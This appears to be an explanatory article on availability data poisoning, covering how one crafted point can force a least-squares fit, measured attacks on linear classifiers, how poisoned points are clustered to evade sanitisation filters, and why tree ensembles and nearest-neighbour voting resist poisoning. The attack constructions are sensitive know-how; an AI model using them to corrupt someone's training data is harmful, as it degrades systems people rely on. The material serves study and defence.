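# Robustness of high-capacity models to availability data poisoning

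## What availability poisoning is, and why it can ruin a linear model

Availability poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes more mistakes overall. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in the 2000s, against worm detectors and spam filters. A handful of bad points can ruin a simple model such as a straight-line fit, but models flexible enough to fit every training point, such as large neural networks and ensembles of deep decision trees, often lose little accuracy from a similar amount of poisoning.

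The usual explanation is that a flexible model fits each bad point locally, changing its predictions near that point but not elsewhere. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) gives a version of this, stating that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples without losing much performance on clean ones. The natural comparison is with a model that cannot fit anything locally, and linear models are the best-studied case.

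### Training data, test error and three kinds of poisoning

Supervised learning starts from a training set of examples, each of which pairs some features with a label. For a spam filter, the features might be word counts and the label "spam" or "legitimate". A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the predictions miss the training labels. The developer then tries the model on a test set of examples not used in training. The test error is the share of these examples that the model gets wrong.

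In data poisoning, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. NIST sorts the attacks by their aim:

- Availability poisoning degrades the model indiscriminately, on all samples. Papers also call it indiscriminate, untargeted or accuracy-degrading poisoning.
- Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a small number of samples that the attacker has picked out.
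- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker therefore needs some control over the inputs at test time as well, and ordinary accuracy may show nothing wrong.

The early spam attack is an example of the first kind. Nelson and colleagues, whose 2008 work NIST describes, wrote spam emails containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. Enough false alarms make a filter useless, and its owner switches it off. This is called an availability attack because it denies people the use of the system.

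According to NIST, availability attacks usually show up in standard performance metrics because the damage is large. An attacker who wants the poisoned model to go into service must also keep the poisoned points inconspicuous. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) design their attack on regression models to avoid detection, reasoning that a defender who notices the poison may throw away the whole training set. Their attacker accepts less damage per point to lower the risk of discovery, and compensates by using more points.

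### What the attacker controls and knows

Comparing results on poisoning requires knowing what each attacker could control. The weakest attacker can only change the labels of existing training points, which is called label flipping. This requires no knowledge of the model, but NIST warns that it may take a large percentage of bad samples to reduce overall performance. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the features while someone else assigns the labels. This happens in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus engines then label it. The strongest attacker controls both features and labels, and can produce crafted points, whose features (and sometimes labels) are optimised to do the most damage.

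In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) distinguish poisoning a training set by adding points from poisoning it by altering the points already there. They regard adding as the more realistic threat, since anyone who posts material on the web can do it if a developer later scrapes the page. Altering existing points requires either a break-in or a data owner who perturbs an entire collection so that nobody can usefully train on it. Some experiments instead replace clean points with bad ones, which also removes good information.

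The poisoning fraction is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, but authors calculate it differently. Lu and colleagues divide the number of added points by the number of clean points, so adding 300 points to 10,000 clean ones gives a fraction of 3%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide by the total number of clean and poisoned points, which gives 2.9%. The difference is negligible here but grows as the attacker adds more points. If the attacker adds as many points as the clean set contains, the fraction is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

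The values an attacker can use are also limited. A pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, and a word count cannot be negative or fractional. A developer may also discard points that lie too far from the rest. Theoretical work sometimes drops all such limits and lets the attacker choose any value. For linear models, whether these limits apply determines whether a single poisoned point can ruin the model or only do minor damage.

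NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. White-box attackers know the training data, the model and its settings; black-box attackers know almost nothing; and gray-box attackers fall in between. Lu and colleagues classify availability attackers more finely. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows everything, including the test data; a "training-only" attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure; and a "training-data-only" attacker knows only the training data. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers make them because a defence that survives the worst case should also survive weaker attackers.

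A well-informed attacker faces a nested, or bilevel, optimisation problem. In the inner problem, the defender finds the parameters that minimise the loss on clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned points so that those parameters do as badly as possible on clean data. The attacker's choice acts only through training, so each candidate set of points requires, in principle, solving the inner problem again. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) treats a case that is about as favourable as these problems get. The attacker adds a fixed number of points with labels set in advance and features between 0 and 1, and the defender's loss has a single minimum, so one equation (the gradient equals zero) can replace the inner problem. Even so, the combined problem is nonconvex,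 and a solver can stop at an attack that is good but not the best.

### Capacity, and how flexible models learn

Capacity describes the variety of labellings a model class can fit. For example, there are 1,024 ways to label ten distinct points on a line with pluses and minuses. A classifier that cuts the line once, with plus on one side and minus on the other, can reproduce only 20 of these labellings, while a classifier with nine cuts can reproduce them all.

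A model interpolates when it fits every training point exactly, including those with wrong labels. It is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to do this. Both terms can also apply to linear models, since a linear regression with more features than training points can usually interpolate. However, developers often add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which stops a linear model from using all the capacity its features would allow.

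Four kinds of flexible model matter most for poisoning, and they learn in quite different ways.

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the features. The training algorithm begins with all the points in one group. It tries possible thresholds on each feature ("is feature 7 below 0.4?") and picks the split that leaves the two groups purest, meaning that each contains mostly one label. It then splits each group in the same way. If nothing stops it early, it continues until every final group, or leaf, holds a single label. A new input follows the questions down to a leaf and receives the majority label there. A fully grown tree interpolates, unless two training points have identical features and different labels.

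A random forest combines the votes of hundreds of such trees. For each tree, the algorithm draws a sample with replacement from the training set, equal in size to the original, which leaves out about 37% of the points on average. At each split, it considers only a small random subset of the features. Both steps make the trees differ, so their individual errors tend to cancel in the vote. The algorithm trains each tree independently, without using the errors of the others.

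Boosting fits trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of the sum of the earlier trees. In AdaBoost, the classic version, all training points start with equal weight. The algorithm fits a small tree, raises the weight of the points that tree misclassified, and fits the next tree to the reweighted data. Gradient boosting instead uses the slope of the loss at each training point. For squared loss, this is the gap between the label and the current prediction, up to sign. The next tree fits these gaps, and the algorithm adds a small multiple of that tree to the running total. After enough rounds, the total can match every training label. A mislabelled point keeps a high weight, or a large gap, for as long as the ensemble's prediction differs from its label.

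A neural network passes the features through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer produces a score for each label. Training starts from random weights. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss, uses the chain rule to compute how the loss depends on each weight, and moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with the next batch, usually for many passes through the data. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 11 million weights, while CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so the network can easily fit the training set exactly. But unlike a decision tree, a network does not divide the input space into separate leaves, and changing one weight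 can alter predictions for very different inputs. Experiments or proofs are therefore needed to establish whether a network fits a bad point locally, without changing its predictions far from that point.

### A yardstick for damage

The simplest measure of an attack is excess error, the test error after poisoning minus the test error of the same model trained on clean data. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang et al., 2023) calls an attack effective when the excess error exceeds the poisoning fraction, a criterion it traces to earlier papers on attacks. An attacker who adds 3% bad points must therefore raise the test error by more than three percentage points, which means the bad points spoil more than their own share of predictions.

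This yardstick is crude, and it is lenient when error rates are low. At a 3% poisoning fraction, a classifier whose error rises from 0.3% to 3.0% still counts as having resisted, even though it makes ten times as many mistakes as before. Suya and colleagues concede that the ratio of the new error to the original might matter more in security-critical applications.

### One point can move least squares anywhere

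Least squares is a standard way to fit a linear model, and it has no built-in protection against extreme points. It chooses a weight vector w to minimise half the sum of squared residuals:

½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ holds the features of point i, yᵢ is its label, and the residual w·xᵢ − yᵢ is the amount by which the prediction overshoots the label. Each training point contributes its residual times its features, (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, to the gradient, and training stops at a w where these contributions sum to zero. Because the function is convex, any such w is a minimum.

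Nothing limits the pull of a single point if its values have no limit. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, turns this into a short proof that one added point can make any weight vector optimal, however many clean points there are. Pick the weights v that the attacker wants. Let g be the total gradient of the clean data at v:

g = Σ (v·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

The attacker adds one point with features x\* = −g and label y\* = v·x\* − 1. Its residual at v is v·x\* − y\* = 1, so it contributes x\* = −g to the gradient. This cancels the clean gradient g, so the total gradient at v is zero and, by convexity, v minimises the loss on the poisoned set. If the clean features span every direction, the minimum is unique and least squares must return v. One point is enough however large the clean set is, though a larger clean set makes g longer, so the point needs larger values.

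The attacker can also trade off how extreme the features are against how extreme the label is. For any nonzero r, the point with features −g/r and label v·x\* − r works equally well. A large r gives moderate features and a label that is far off, and a small r gives the reverse.

For example, if 100 clean points lie exactly on the line y = x and their squared features sum to 100, the least-squares slope with no intercept is Σxy/Σx² = 100/100 = 1. Adding the single point (10, −30) changes the numerator to 100 − 300 = −200 and the denominator to 100 + 100 = 200, so the slope becomes −1. One point in 101 has reversed the sign of the model's prediction at every input except zero. In the terms of the proof, the clean gradient at a slope of −1 is −200, and the added point cancels it by contributing its residual times its feature, 20 × 10 = 200.

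Suppose instead that the developer accepts only features and labels between −1 and 1. The worst point is then (1, −1), which lowers the slope to 99/101, or about 0.98. Three such points lower it to 97/103, or about 0.94. To reach a slope of zero, the attacker needs 100 copies, as many as there are clean points, and no number of copies will bring it to −1. Hoang notes more generally that bounds on the features block the one-point construction. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier whose loss keeps the residual part of each pull below one, the amount of poison needed depends on the target even without such bounds.

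The damage in the first case is so complete because the model has only one slope. The bad point at x = 10 changes the prediction at x = −3 because both predictions use that slope. A linear model with more features has more weights, but no weight affects predictions only near the bad point.

### Seven datasets at 3% poisoning

Real training sets have bounded features, and classifiers usually aren't trained with least squares. Suya and colleagues measured what crafted points can do under those conditions. They trained two linear classifiers, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which penalises every point that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The attacker knew all the clean data and the training procedure, and added crafted points equal to 3% of the clean training set, with every feature kept within a permitted range. The defender did not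 filter the training data.

They ran four of the strongest published attacks and kept the most damaging result for each dataset. Three of the datasets are pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, Enron contains spam and legitimate email, and Adult contains census records. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of points nearest to the clean model's boundary. Errors in the table are percentages. The last two columns give measures for the SVM that are relevant to the explanation below.

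| Dataset | SVM error, clean → poisoned | SVM excess | Logistic error, clean → poisoned | Logistic excess | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 → 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 → 2.9 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 → 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 → 4.0 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5 → 24.7 | 3.2 | 20.1 → 22.6 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 → 10.9 | 6.6 | 5.1 → 10.9 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
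| Dogfish | 0.8 → 8.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 → 8.5 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 → 34.8 | 31.9 | 2.5 → 35.6 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 → 33.3 | 33.1 | 0.3 → 33.3 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The same amount of poisoned data lowered accuracy by two points on one dataset and by more than thirty on another. The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of attack. Judged by whether excess error exceeded the poisoning budget, the attacks succeeded on both versions of Enron, on Dogfish and on MNIST 4–9, and failed on the other two digit pairs. Adult is borderline, since Suya and colleagues class it as robust even though the SVM's excess error of 3.2 points is slightly above the 3% budget.

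Clean accuracy is a poor guide to vulnerability. The SVM on Filtered Enron has the lowest error before poisoning, 0.2%, but misclassifies a third of its inputs afterward. On Adult, it misclassifies a fifth of its inputs before poisoning and barely more afterward.

The Dogfish row needs a caveat because the attacks raised the SVM's error to 31.8% on the test set but only to 6.5% on the clean training points. A poisoning budget of 0.1%, about two points for a training set of 1,800, raised the test error from 0.8% to 9.5%. Suya and colleagues attribute the gap between test and training error to overfitting by the attack. The attacker could see the test points, which were few and high-dimensional, so the optimisation found directions that hurt those particular points. They therefore used training and test errors together to estimate the harm on fresh data. The 6.5% figure is probably fairer for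 an attacker without access to the test set.

### Why some datasets resist

To explain the spread, Suya and colleagues first solved a toy case exactly. Two classes lie along a line, each with a bell-shaped distribution of standard deviation σ but with different means. The attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u. The learner chooses the boundary and which side to call positive, but cannot change the scale of its single weight. The best attack places points only at the two extremes and mislabels them, with "positive" at −u and "negative" at u.

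If the poison outweighs the clean data, the classifier swaps its sides, and a clean error of 2% becomes 98%. This swap corresponds to the reversed slope in the least-squares example, and it becomes more likely as u grows. If the poison doesn't outweigh the clean data, the boundary only shifts, and the harm depends on how many clean points it passes over. For example, if the class means are 2 apart and the boundary moves by 0.5, the error rises from 2.3% to 8.0% when σ = 0.5, but from 0.1% to only 3.3% when σ = 1/3, because the classes are tighter.

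For data with many features they measure the same quantities along one direction, that of the clean model's weight vector. Separation (Sep) is the distance between the two class means in that direction, SD is the spread within the classes, and Size is the length of the permitted set. They also prove a ceiling on the harm from any attack:

poisoned error ≤ clean loss + ε × (loss of a point misplaced by the full Size)

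Here ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. Well-separated, compact classes keep the first term small, and a small permitted set limits the second.

The measurements fit this account fairly well. On Enron, the class means are barely more than one standard deviation apart, and the permitted set is about a hundred times as long as that gap. An email can repeat a tell-tale word a very large number of times, so a crafted point can lie extremely far out. On MNIST 6–9, the means are almost seven standard deviations apart, and the permitted set is only about four times as long as the gap.

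The more convincing evidence comes from an experiment that varied only one factor. Pixels in MNIST 1–7 lie between 0 and 1. Suya and colleagues left the clean data untouched but let the attacker use pixel values up to a maximum c. The SVM's excess error grew from 2.4 points at c = 1 to 4.9 at c = 3, 7.8 at c = 5 and 15.6 at c = 10, so the dataset that had looked robust no longer was. The attack is not practical, because images with such pixels do not exist, but it isolates the effect of the permitted range. They also tried to vary class separation by replacing easy digits with copies of those near the boundary. Excess error rose from 2.4 to as much as 8.1 points, but Sep/Size fell along with Sep/SD, so the cause is less clear.

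Better features also seem to help. When the linear classifier used features from an image network trained for longer, ships and trucks separated more cleanly and the excess error fell. Excess error had a correlation of −0.98 with both Sep/SD and Sep/Size. When the network's training data included no ships or trucks, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

Suya and colleagues describe most of this as correlation, and one of the seven datasets, Adult, fits only after an adjustment. Its figure of 9.65 comes from the test points that the clean model already classified correctly. On all test points the figure drops to 1.45, close to Enron's, although Adult is hard to poison. They argue that the adjustment is justified because excess error concerns newly created mistakes. That is reasonable, but needing the adjustment means that nobody could have inferred Adult's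 robustness from the raw data.

Resistance to today's attacks also doesn't prove that a dataset is safe. For the SVM, the numerically computed upper bound on the error under poisoning is 20.1% on MNIST 1–7, where the best attack reached 3.6%, and 34.9% on Dogfish, where the best attack reached 8.7%. Suya and colleagues suspect that the strongest possible attack falls well below the bound, because the bound uses training loss in place of actual mistakes and so overestimates the error. For logistic regression, Costa and colleagues degraded predictive performance on most of eight datasets with attacks found by local search. Their reformulation for exact optimisation gave much tighter limits on what a better attack could achieve, but proving that an attack is the best possible remained difficult.

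### Filtering and regularisation

One defence is to shrink the permitted set by discarding outliers before training. On Enron, Suya and colleagues applied two standard filters that remove points far from the centre of their class. Sep/Size improved from 0.01 to 0.11, and the SVM's poisoned error fell from 34.8% to 28.8%, but the excess error was still more than eight times the poisoning fraction.

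Attackers can design poisoned points to get past filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested linear SVMs behind a range of anomaly detectors, again with added points equal to 3% of the clean set. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative. Part of the method was to cluster the poisoned points tightly in a few places, because a detector that looks for isolated points does not flag one with several close neighbours, even when the whole cluster is far from the clean data. To get past detectors that measure distance from the class centre, the attack optimises the poisoned points under the constraint that they stay within the cutoff. Removing the points that the model fits worst does not solve the problem either, since the attacker can choose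 points on which the poisoned model has a low loss.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make a linear model more vulnerable to poisoning, even though it seems a more principled remedy because it reduces the effect that any one point can have on the weights. Their explanation is that the model becomes less able to fit the small fraction of poisoned points. This would matter because a point contributes to the gradient for as long as the model fits it badly. In an SVM, a point contributes nothing once it is on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it. A strongly regularised model can fit the poisoned points only by moving a boundary that all the clean points share, and if it cannot move the boundary far enough, the poisoned points continue to influence the weights.

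## How trees and nearest neighbours fit an outlier locally

A strongly regularised linear model remains exposed to poisoned points because it cannot fit them. A fully grown decision tree can give each one a leaf of its own. The argument that flexible models are robust for this reason runs as follows:

1. The model can fit the poisoned points exactly.
2. Training picks a fit that changes predictions only near those points.
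3. Few test points lie near them.
4. Therefore the average test error rises little.

High capacity guarantees only the first premise. A polynomial of high enough degree also passes through every training point, but a single bad point can make it swing widely across its whole range. The second premise depends on which of the many models that fit the data the training algorithm returns, and the third depends on where the bad points are.

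Statisticians first made this argument about random noise. In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) used it to explain why both methods predict well even though they fit every wrong label in the training set. Random errors are scattered independently, but an adversary can put wrong labels side by side, so that they look like a real pattern, or where test inputs are common. An adversary who adds points can also copy a clean point and reverse its label, in which case no model can fit both.

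### One outlier on a line

Wyner and colleagues begin with a regression problem in which every point lies on the line y = x except one outlier at x = 0.4. The outlier shifts a least-squares line along its whole length. A curve that passes through every point can follow the true line, jump to the outlier and come straight back.

For example, take eleven points at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and raise the one at x = 0.4 by 1. The least-squares line is now too high everywhere, by 0.14 at the left end and 0.05 at the right. A fit that joins neighbouring points with straight segments is wrong only between x = 0.3 and x = 0.5.

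But averaged over the whole interval, the joined-up fit is off by 0.10 and the least-squares line by 0.09, so fitting the outlier locally does not by itself reduce the average error. Making the spike narrower does. A spike of the same height but only 0.02 wide at its base is off by only 0.01 on average. Wyner and colleagues show the same effect with two interpolating curves, where the narrower spike does less damage.

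### How deep trees isolate a bad point

Suppose a mislabelled point sits in a region where all the other labels are correct. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure must separate this point from its neighbours. Two cuts on a single feature may be enough, one on either side of the point. The leaf is then narrow in that feature but extends across the whole region being split in the others, so in a dataset with two features it is a thin strip.

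Every input in the strip gets the wrong label, so a single deep tree is a poor classifier. Another tree in a random forest is trained on a different sample of the data, with a different choice of features at each split, so it may isolate the same bad point with a strip that runs in another direction. The two strips overlap little beyond the bad point, so a majority vote over many trees removes most of the damage.

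At the bad point itself, the forest still predicts the wrong label, because about 63% of the trees, a majority, have the point in their sample and reproduce its label. A nearby input gets the wrong label only if more than half of all the trees have strips that cover it. If there are no other bad points nearby, those must include about 79% of the trees that trained on the bad point (0.50/0.63). Since the strips run in different directions, the share of these trees whose strips cover an input drops below that level a short distance from the bad point.

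Wyner and colleagues call the result "spiked-smooth". Averaging makes the classifier smooth over most of the input space but leaves tiny spikes where it matches the noisy points. They do not define the term formally but give logistic regression as a counterexample, because it must predict the same label everywhere on one side of its boundary.

AdaBoost also averages classifiers, although this is less obvious because each of its trees depends on the errors of the earlier ones. To show this, Wyner and colleagues divided a run of 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. Each block fitted all the training data on its own. The full model is therefore a weighted sum of ten interpolating classifiers, and their mistakes near the bad points partly cancel.

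Cancellation works better when the classifiers make different mistakes. In a simulation with five features, the errors of different blocks of AdaBoost had an average correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.81 for groups of trees from a random forest and 0.92 for bagging, which resamples the data but lets every split use all the features. Wyner and colleagues saw the low correlation for AdaBoost in a few datasets but could not say when it holds in general.

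### How small the spikes can get

Wyner and colleagues also calculate how little harm an interpolating ensemble of trees could do. In their calculation, each training label is correct with probability p, and the correct label is the same everywhere. The n training points lie in a square divided into n columns and n rows, with exactly one point in each column and each row. Trees usually place their thresholds midway between neighbouring values, so the smallest area they can mark off is one cell of this grid.

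With d features there are n^d cells. On average (1 − p)n training points have the wrong label, and each of them needs only its own cell. The share of the space that gets the wrong prediction is then

(1 − p)n / n^d = (1 − p) / n^(d−1)

With 20 points, two features and a quarter of the labels wrong, this is 5 cells out of 400, or 1.25%. With 2,000 points, it is 500 cells out of 4 million, or 0.0125%. The share shrinks towards zero because the number of bad points grows as n while the number of cells grows as n². More features make it shrink faster. With only one feature, the share stays at 1 − p for any n, because every cell contains a training point.

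This is the best case, and other models that fit the same 20 points do much worse. A tree ensemble restricted to the horizontal feature must mislabel a bad point's whole column, which is 25% of the square. The formula also measures volume, so it equals the error rate only if test inputs are spread evenly. If they are concentrated in a few cells, an attacker who can place points there can cause a much higher error rate than the formula gives.

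The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training point, so it also fits every training label and confines a bad point's influence to its surroundings. But as Mease and Wyner (2008) point out in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, each of the n training points determines the label on about 1/n of the space on average. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the classifier is wrong on about 20% of the space, and adding more data does not reduce that share.

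### Simulations with 20% wrong labels

To see how close real algorithms come to the ideal, Wyner and colleagues spread 400 training points over a square and labelled 80 of them −1 at random. The best rule is to predict +1 everywhere. The nearest-neighbour classifier predicted +1 on 79% of the square, AdaBoost with trees up to eight splits deep on 87%, and a random forest of 500 trees on 94%. All three fitted the wrong labels, so the differences come from the size of the spikes. The forest was still wrong on 6% of the square, far more than the 0.05% the formula gives for the best case.

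The second simulation used 20 features and 5,000 training points, of which 1,000 had the label −1. On 10,000 fresh test points, AdaBoost disagreed with the best rule on 14.33% after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 rounds and 0.08% after 1,000 rounds. A random forest disagreed with the best rule on one point.

The paper's text describes AdaBoost's percentages as the share of test points "classified as +1". That cannot be right, because +1 is the majority label here and the same passage reports 99.92% agreement with the best rule. The plot's caption describes them as the share that differs from the best rule, which is consistent with that figure. The mistake probably comes from Mease and Wyner's earlier version of the experiment, in which +1 was the minority label. Mease and Wyner averaged 100 runs and found that AdaBoost's test error after 1,000 rounds was 0.200, equal to the lowest possible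 error to three decimals.

Two random points in the 20-dimensional unit cube are typically about 1.8 apart, so a random test point is almost never close to a mislabelled training point. Wyner and colleagues therefore also tested inputs only 0.1 away from each mislabelled point. The nearest-neighbour classifier got all of them wrong. AdaBoost's error on them was at first much higher than on random inputs, but it kept falling for many rounds after the model had fitted all the training data.

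A model that always predicted the majority label would have scored perfectly in both simulations. A third simulation is a fairer test because the correct label depended on whether a point lay inside a circle. Each of the 1,000 training labels had a 10% chance of being wrong, and no classifier can get below 10% error on test labels with the same noise. AdaBoost and the random forest both had about 13% error, a single tree pruned to a modest size had 18%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier had 20%. The pruned tree did not fit the noise, but it was too simple to match the circle's boundary.

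In a response published with Mease and Wyner's paper, Kristin Bennett offers another account of why AdaBoost resists noise. She argues that AdaBoost sometimes converges so slowly that even many rounds amount to stopping early, and that at other times it has already converged and hardly changes any more. Her account does not require averaging, but it does not easily explain why the error near bad points keeps falling after the model has fitted them.

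### Why boosted stumps do worse

In the simulations, boosted stumps overfitted more than boosted deep trees. A stump is a tree with a single split, so boosted stumps make a simpler model, and the conventional advice was to use them on noisy data to avoid overfitting.

The reason is that each stump uses one feature, so the total score of the ensemble is a sum of one-feature functions. With two features, it has the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). Take two bad points, at (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), in a region where the correct score is positive. To fit both, the model needs

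f₁(a₁) + f₂(a₂) < 0 and f₁(b₁) + f₂(b₂) < 0

The sum of all four terms is then negative. The same four terms make up the scores at the other two corners of the rectangle, (a₁, b₂) and (b₁, a₂), so at least one of those scores must also be negative. Fitting the two bad points therefore forces an error at a third place, which may be far from both.

Every pair of bad points causes at least one such error, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of bad points. In the grid of 20 points with 5 bad ones, stumps that fit all the labels must get at least 15 cells wrong, while deep trees can get as few as 5 wrong. As n grows, the smallest possible share of wrong cells approaches (1 − p)²/2 for stumps, or about 3% when a quarter of the labels are wrong, and zero for deep trees.

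Mease and Wyner compared stumps with eight-leaf trees on 200 training points with 20 features, only five of which affected the label. The true boundary was a sum of one-feature terms, which should have favoured stumps. With 10% of the labels wrong, the larger trees had the lower error after 1,000 rounds in 96 of 100 runs, by 3.1 percentage points on average. With no wrong labels, the stumps had the lower error in 81 of 100 runs, by 0.9 points on average. The larger trees' advantage therefore came from coping better with noise.

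### Random flips in real data

Wyner and colleagues flipped labels deliberately, because nobody knows which labels are wrong in a real dataset. Their main example contains 5,404 recorded vowels, which the models classify as nasal or oral from five measurements. They used 70% of the recordings for training and flipped 100 of those labels (about 2.6%) at random. The test error rose from 9.0% to 10.2% for boosted deep trees, from 9.4% to 10.0% for the random forest and from 10.5% to 12.6% for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

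The rise in nearest-neighbour error is what we would expect if the damage were purely local. Flipping 2.6% of the labels reverses about 2.6% of the predictions. Of these, 89.5% go from right to wrong and 10.5% from wrong to right, so error should rise by 2.6 × (0.895 − 0.105), or 2.1 percentage points, which matches the observed rise. Error rose less for boosted trees and the forest because their spikes are smaller.

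Wyner and colleagues repeated the test on five smaller datasets, flipping 5% of the labels. The table shows the rise in test error, in percentage points, averaged over 50 random splits into training and test data.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 2.71 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Breast cancer | 2.29 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Pima | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Haberman | 1.55 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
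| German credit | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

In every case the excess error is well below the poisoning fraction, even for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The Haberman result is weaker evidence than it looks, because AdaBoost misclassified 34% of the test points before any flipping. These experiments support the argument when labels are flipped at random, but they do not test it against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

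### Six chosen flips against a vote of eleven

The difference between random and chosen flips is easiest to calculate for k-nearest-neighbour classification, in which the k closest training points vote on the label. Suppose k = 11 and all eleven neighbours of some test input have the correct label. The prediction changes if at least six of the eleven labels flip. If each label flips independently with probability q, the chance of this is

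Σ C(11, j) qʲ (1 − q)¹¹⁻ʲ, summed from j = 6 to 11

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to pick j of the eleven neighbours. For q = 10% the chance is about 0.03%, and for q = 30% it is about 8%. An attacker who knows the test input can simply flip six of its neighbours, which reverses the vote every time. In a training set of 10,000 points, that is 0.06% of the labels.

This classifier resists random noise for a different reason from a forest. It does not fit an isolated bad point, because the other ten neighbours outvote it, so the first premise does not apply.

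An availability attack has to damage many predictions, not just one. Suppose each training point is a neighbour of equally many test inputs. Flipping 1% of the labels then changes 1% of all votes, or an average of 0.11 of the 11 votes for each test input. Reversing a unanimous prediction takes six changed votes, so if every prediction is unanimous, the attacker can reverse at most 0.11/6, or 1.8%, of them. If every prediction were instead decided 6–5, one changed vote would be enough to reverse each, and the same flips could reverse up to 11%. An attacker would therefore concentrate on training points near the boundary between classes and on those that are neighbours of unusually many test inputs.

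In *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023) study how an attacker who may flip at most m labels can choose them to change as many predictions as possible. Because each prediction depends only on nearby points, their algorithm can randomly divide the data into small clusters, try every combination of flips within each to find the best, and then work out how to share the m flips among the clusters. The division separates some points from their neighbours, so the attacker may change fewer predictions than the best possible attack would, but on average the shortfall is at most a chosen share ε of the n predictions.

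Locality limits the harm from each flip, but it also makes the attack easier to plan. The algorithm is far too slow for most data because its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of features and with k/ε. Ihara Centurion and colleagues prove these results but do not measure the effect on any real dataset.

### When a vote gives a guarantee

The same counting can work in the defender's favour. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove that a prediction cannot change as long as the number of poisoned points is no more than

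⌈(s_a − s_b + t) / 2⌉ − 1

Here s_a is the number of votes for the winning label and s_b the number for the runner-up. ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and t is 1 if the winner would also win a tie and 0 otherwise. Each poisoned point can at worst turn one vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. An 11–0 vote therefore survives five poisoned points, an 8–3 vote survives two, and a 6–5 vote survives none. The guarantee holds whether the attacker adds, removes or changes points.

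Guaranteeing many predictions against a large attack requires many neighbours to vote. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. With a smaller k, accuracy without an attack was higher, but guaranteed accuracy fell faster as the amount of poison grew. A classifier with k = 5,000 is no longer a high-capacity model that fits every training point, because it gets its protection from averaging over a wide area instead of fitting outliers locally.

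Certifying each test input separately also overstates how much an attacker can reduce overall accuracy. Three poisoned points might be enough to reverse either of two predictions but not both. Jia and colleagues account for this using a variant where all training points within a fixed radius of the test input vote. They group test inputs with different predicted labels, because removing one training point can take away a vote from only one of those labels. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, certifying inputs jointly raised the guaranteed accuracy by 15.1%.

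Better features help too, as they did for linear models. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million captioned images. On CIFAR10 with 500 poisoned examples, using its features raised the guaranteed accuracy of k-nearest neighbours by 43.0%. The guarantee assumes that nobody has poisoned CLIP.

The theorem also assumes that k is fixed. Developers usually choose k by cross-validation, which means trying many values on held-out parts of the training data and keeping the one with the lowest error. Poison in the training data can therefore affect the choice. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call this indirect influence. In their example, a poisoned point that is not among a test input's three nearest neighbours changes the best k from 3 to 5, and the votes of the two extra neighbours reverse the prediction. They therefore call Jia and colleagues'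 check unsound when the developer tunes k on the poisoned data.

Indirect influence is an exception to the second premise, because a distant point has changed the prediction through k. The model fits data locally, but it uses the same k everywhere.

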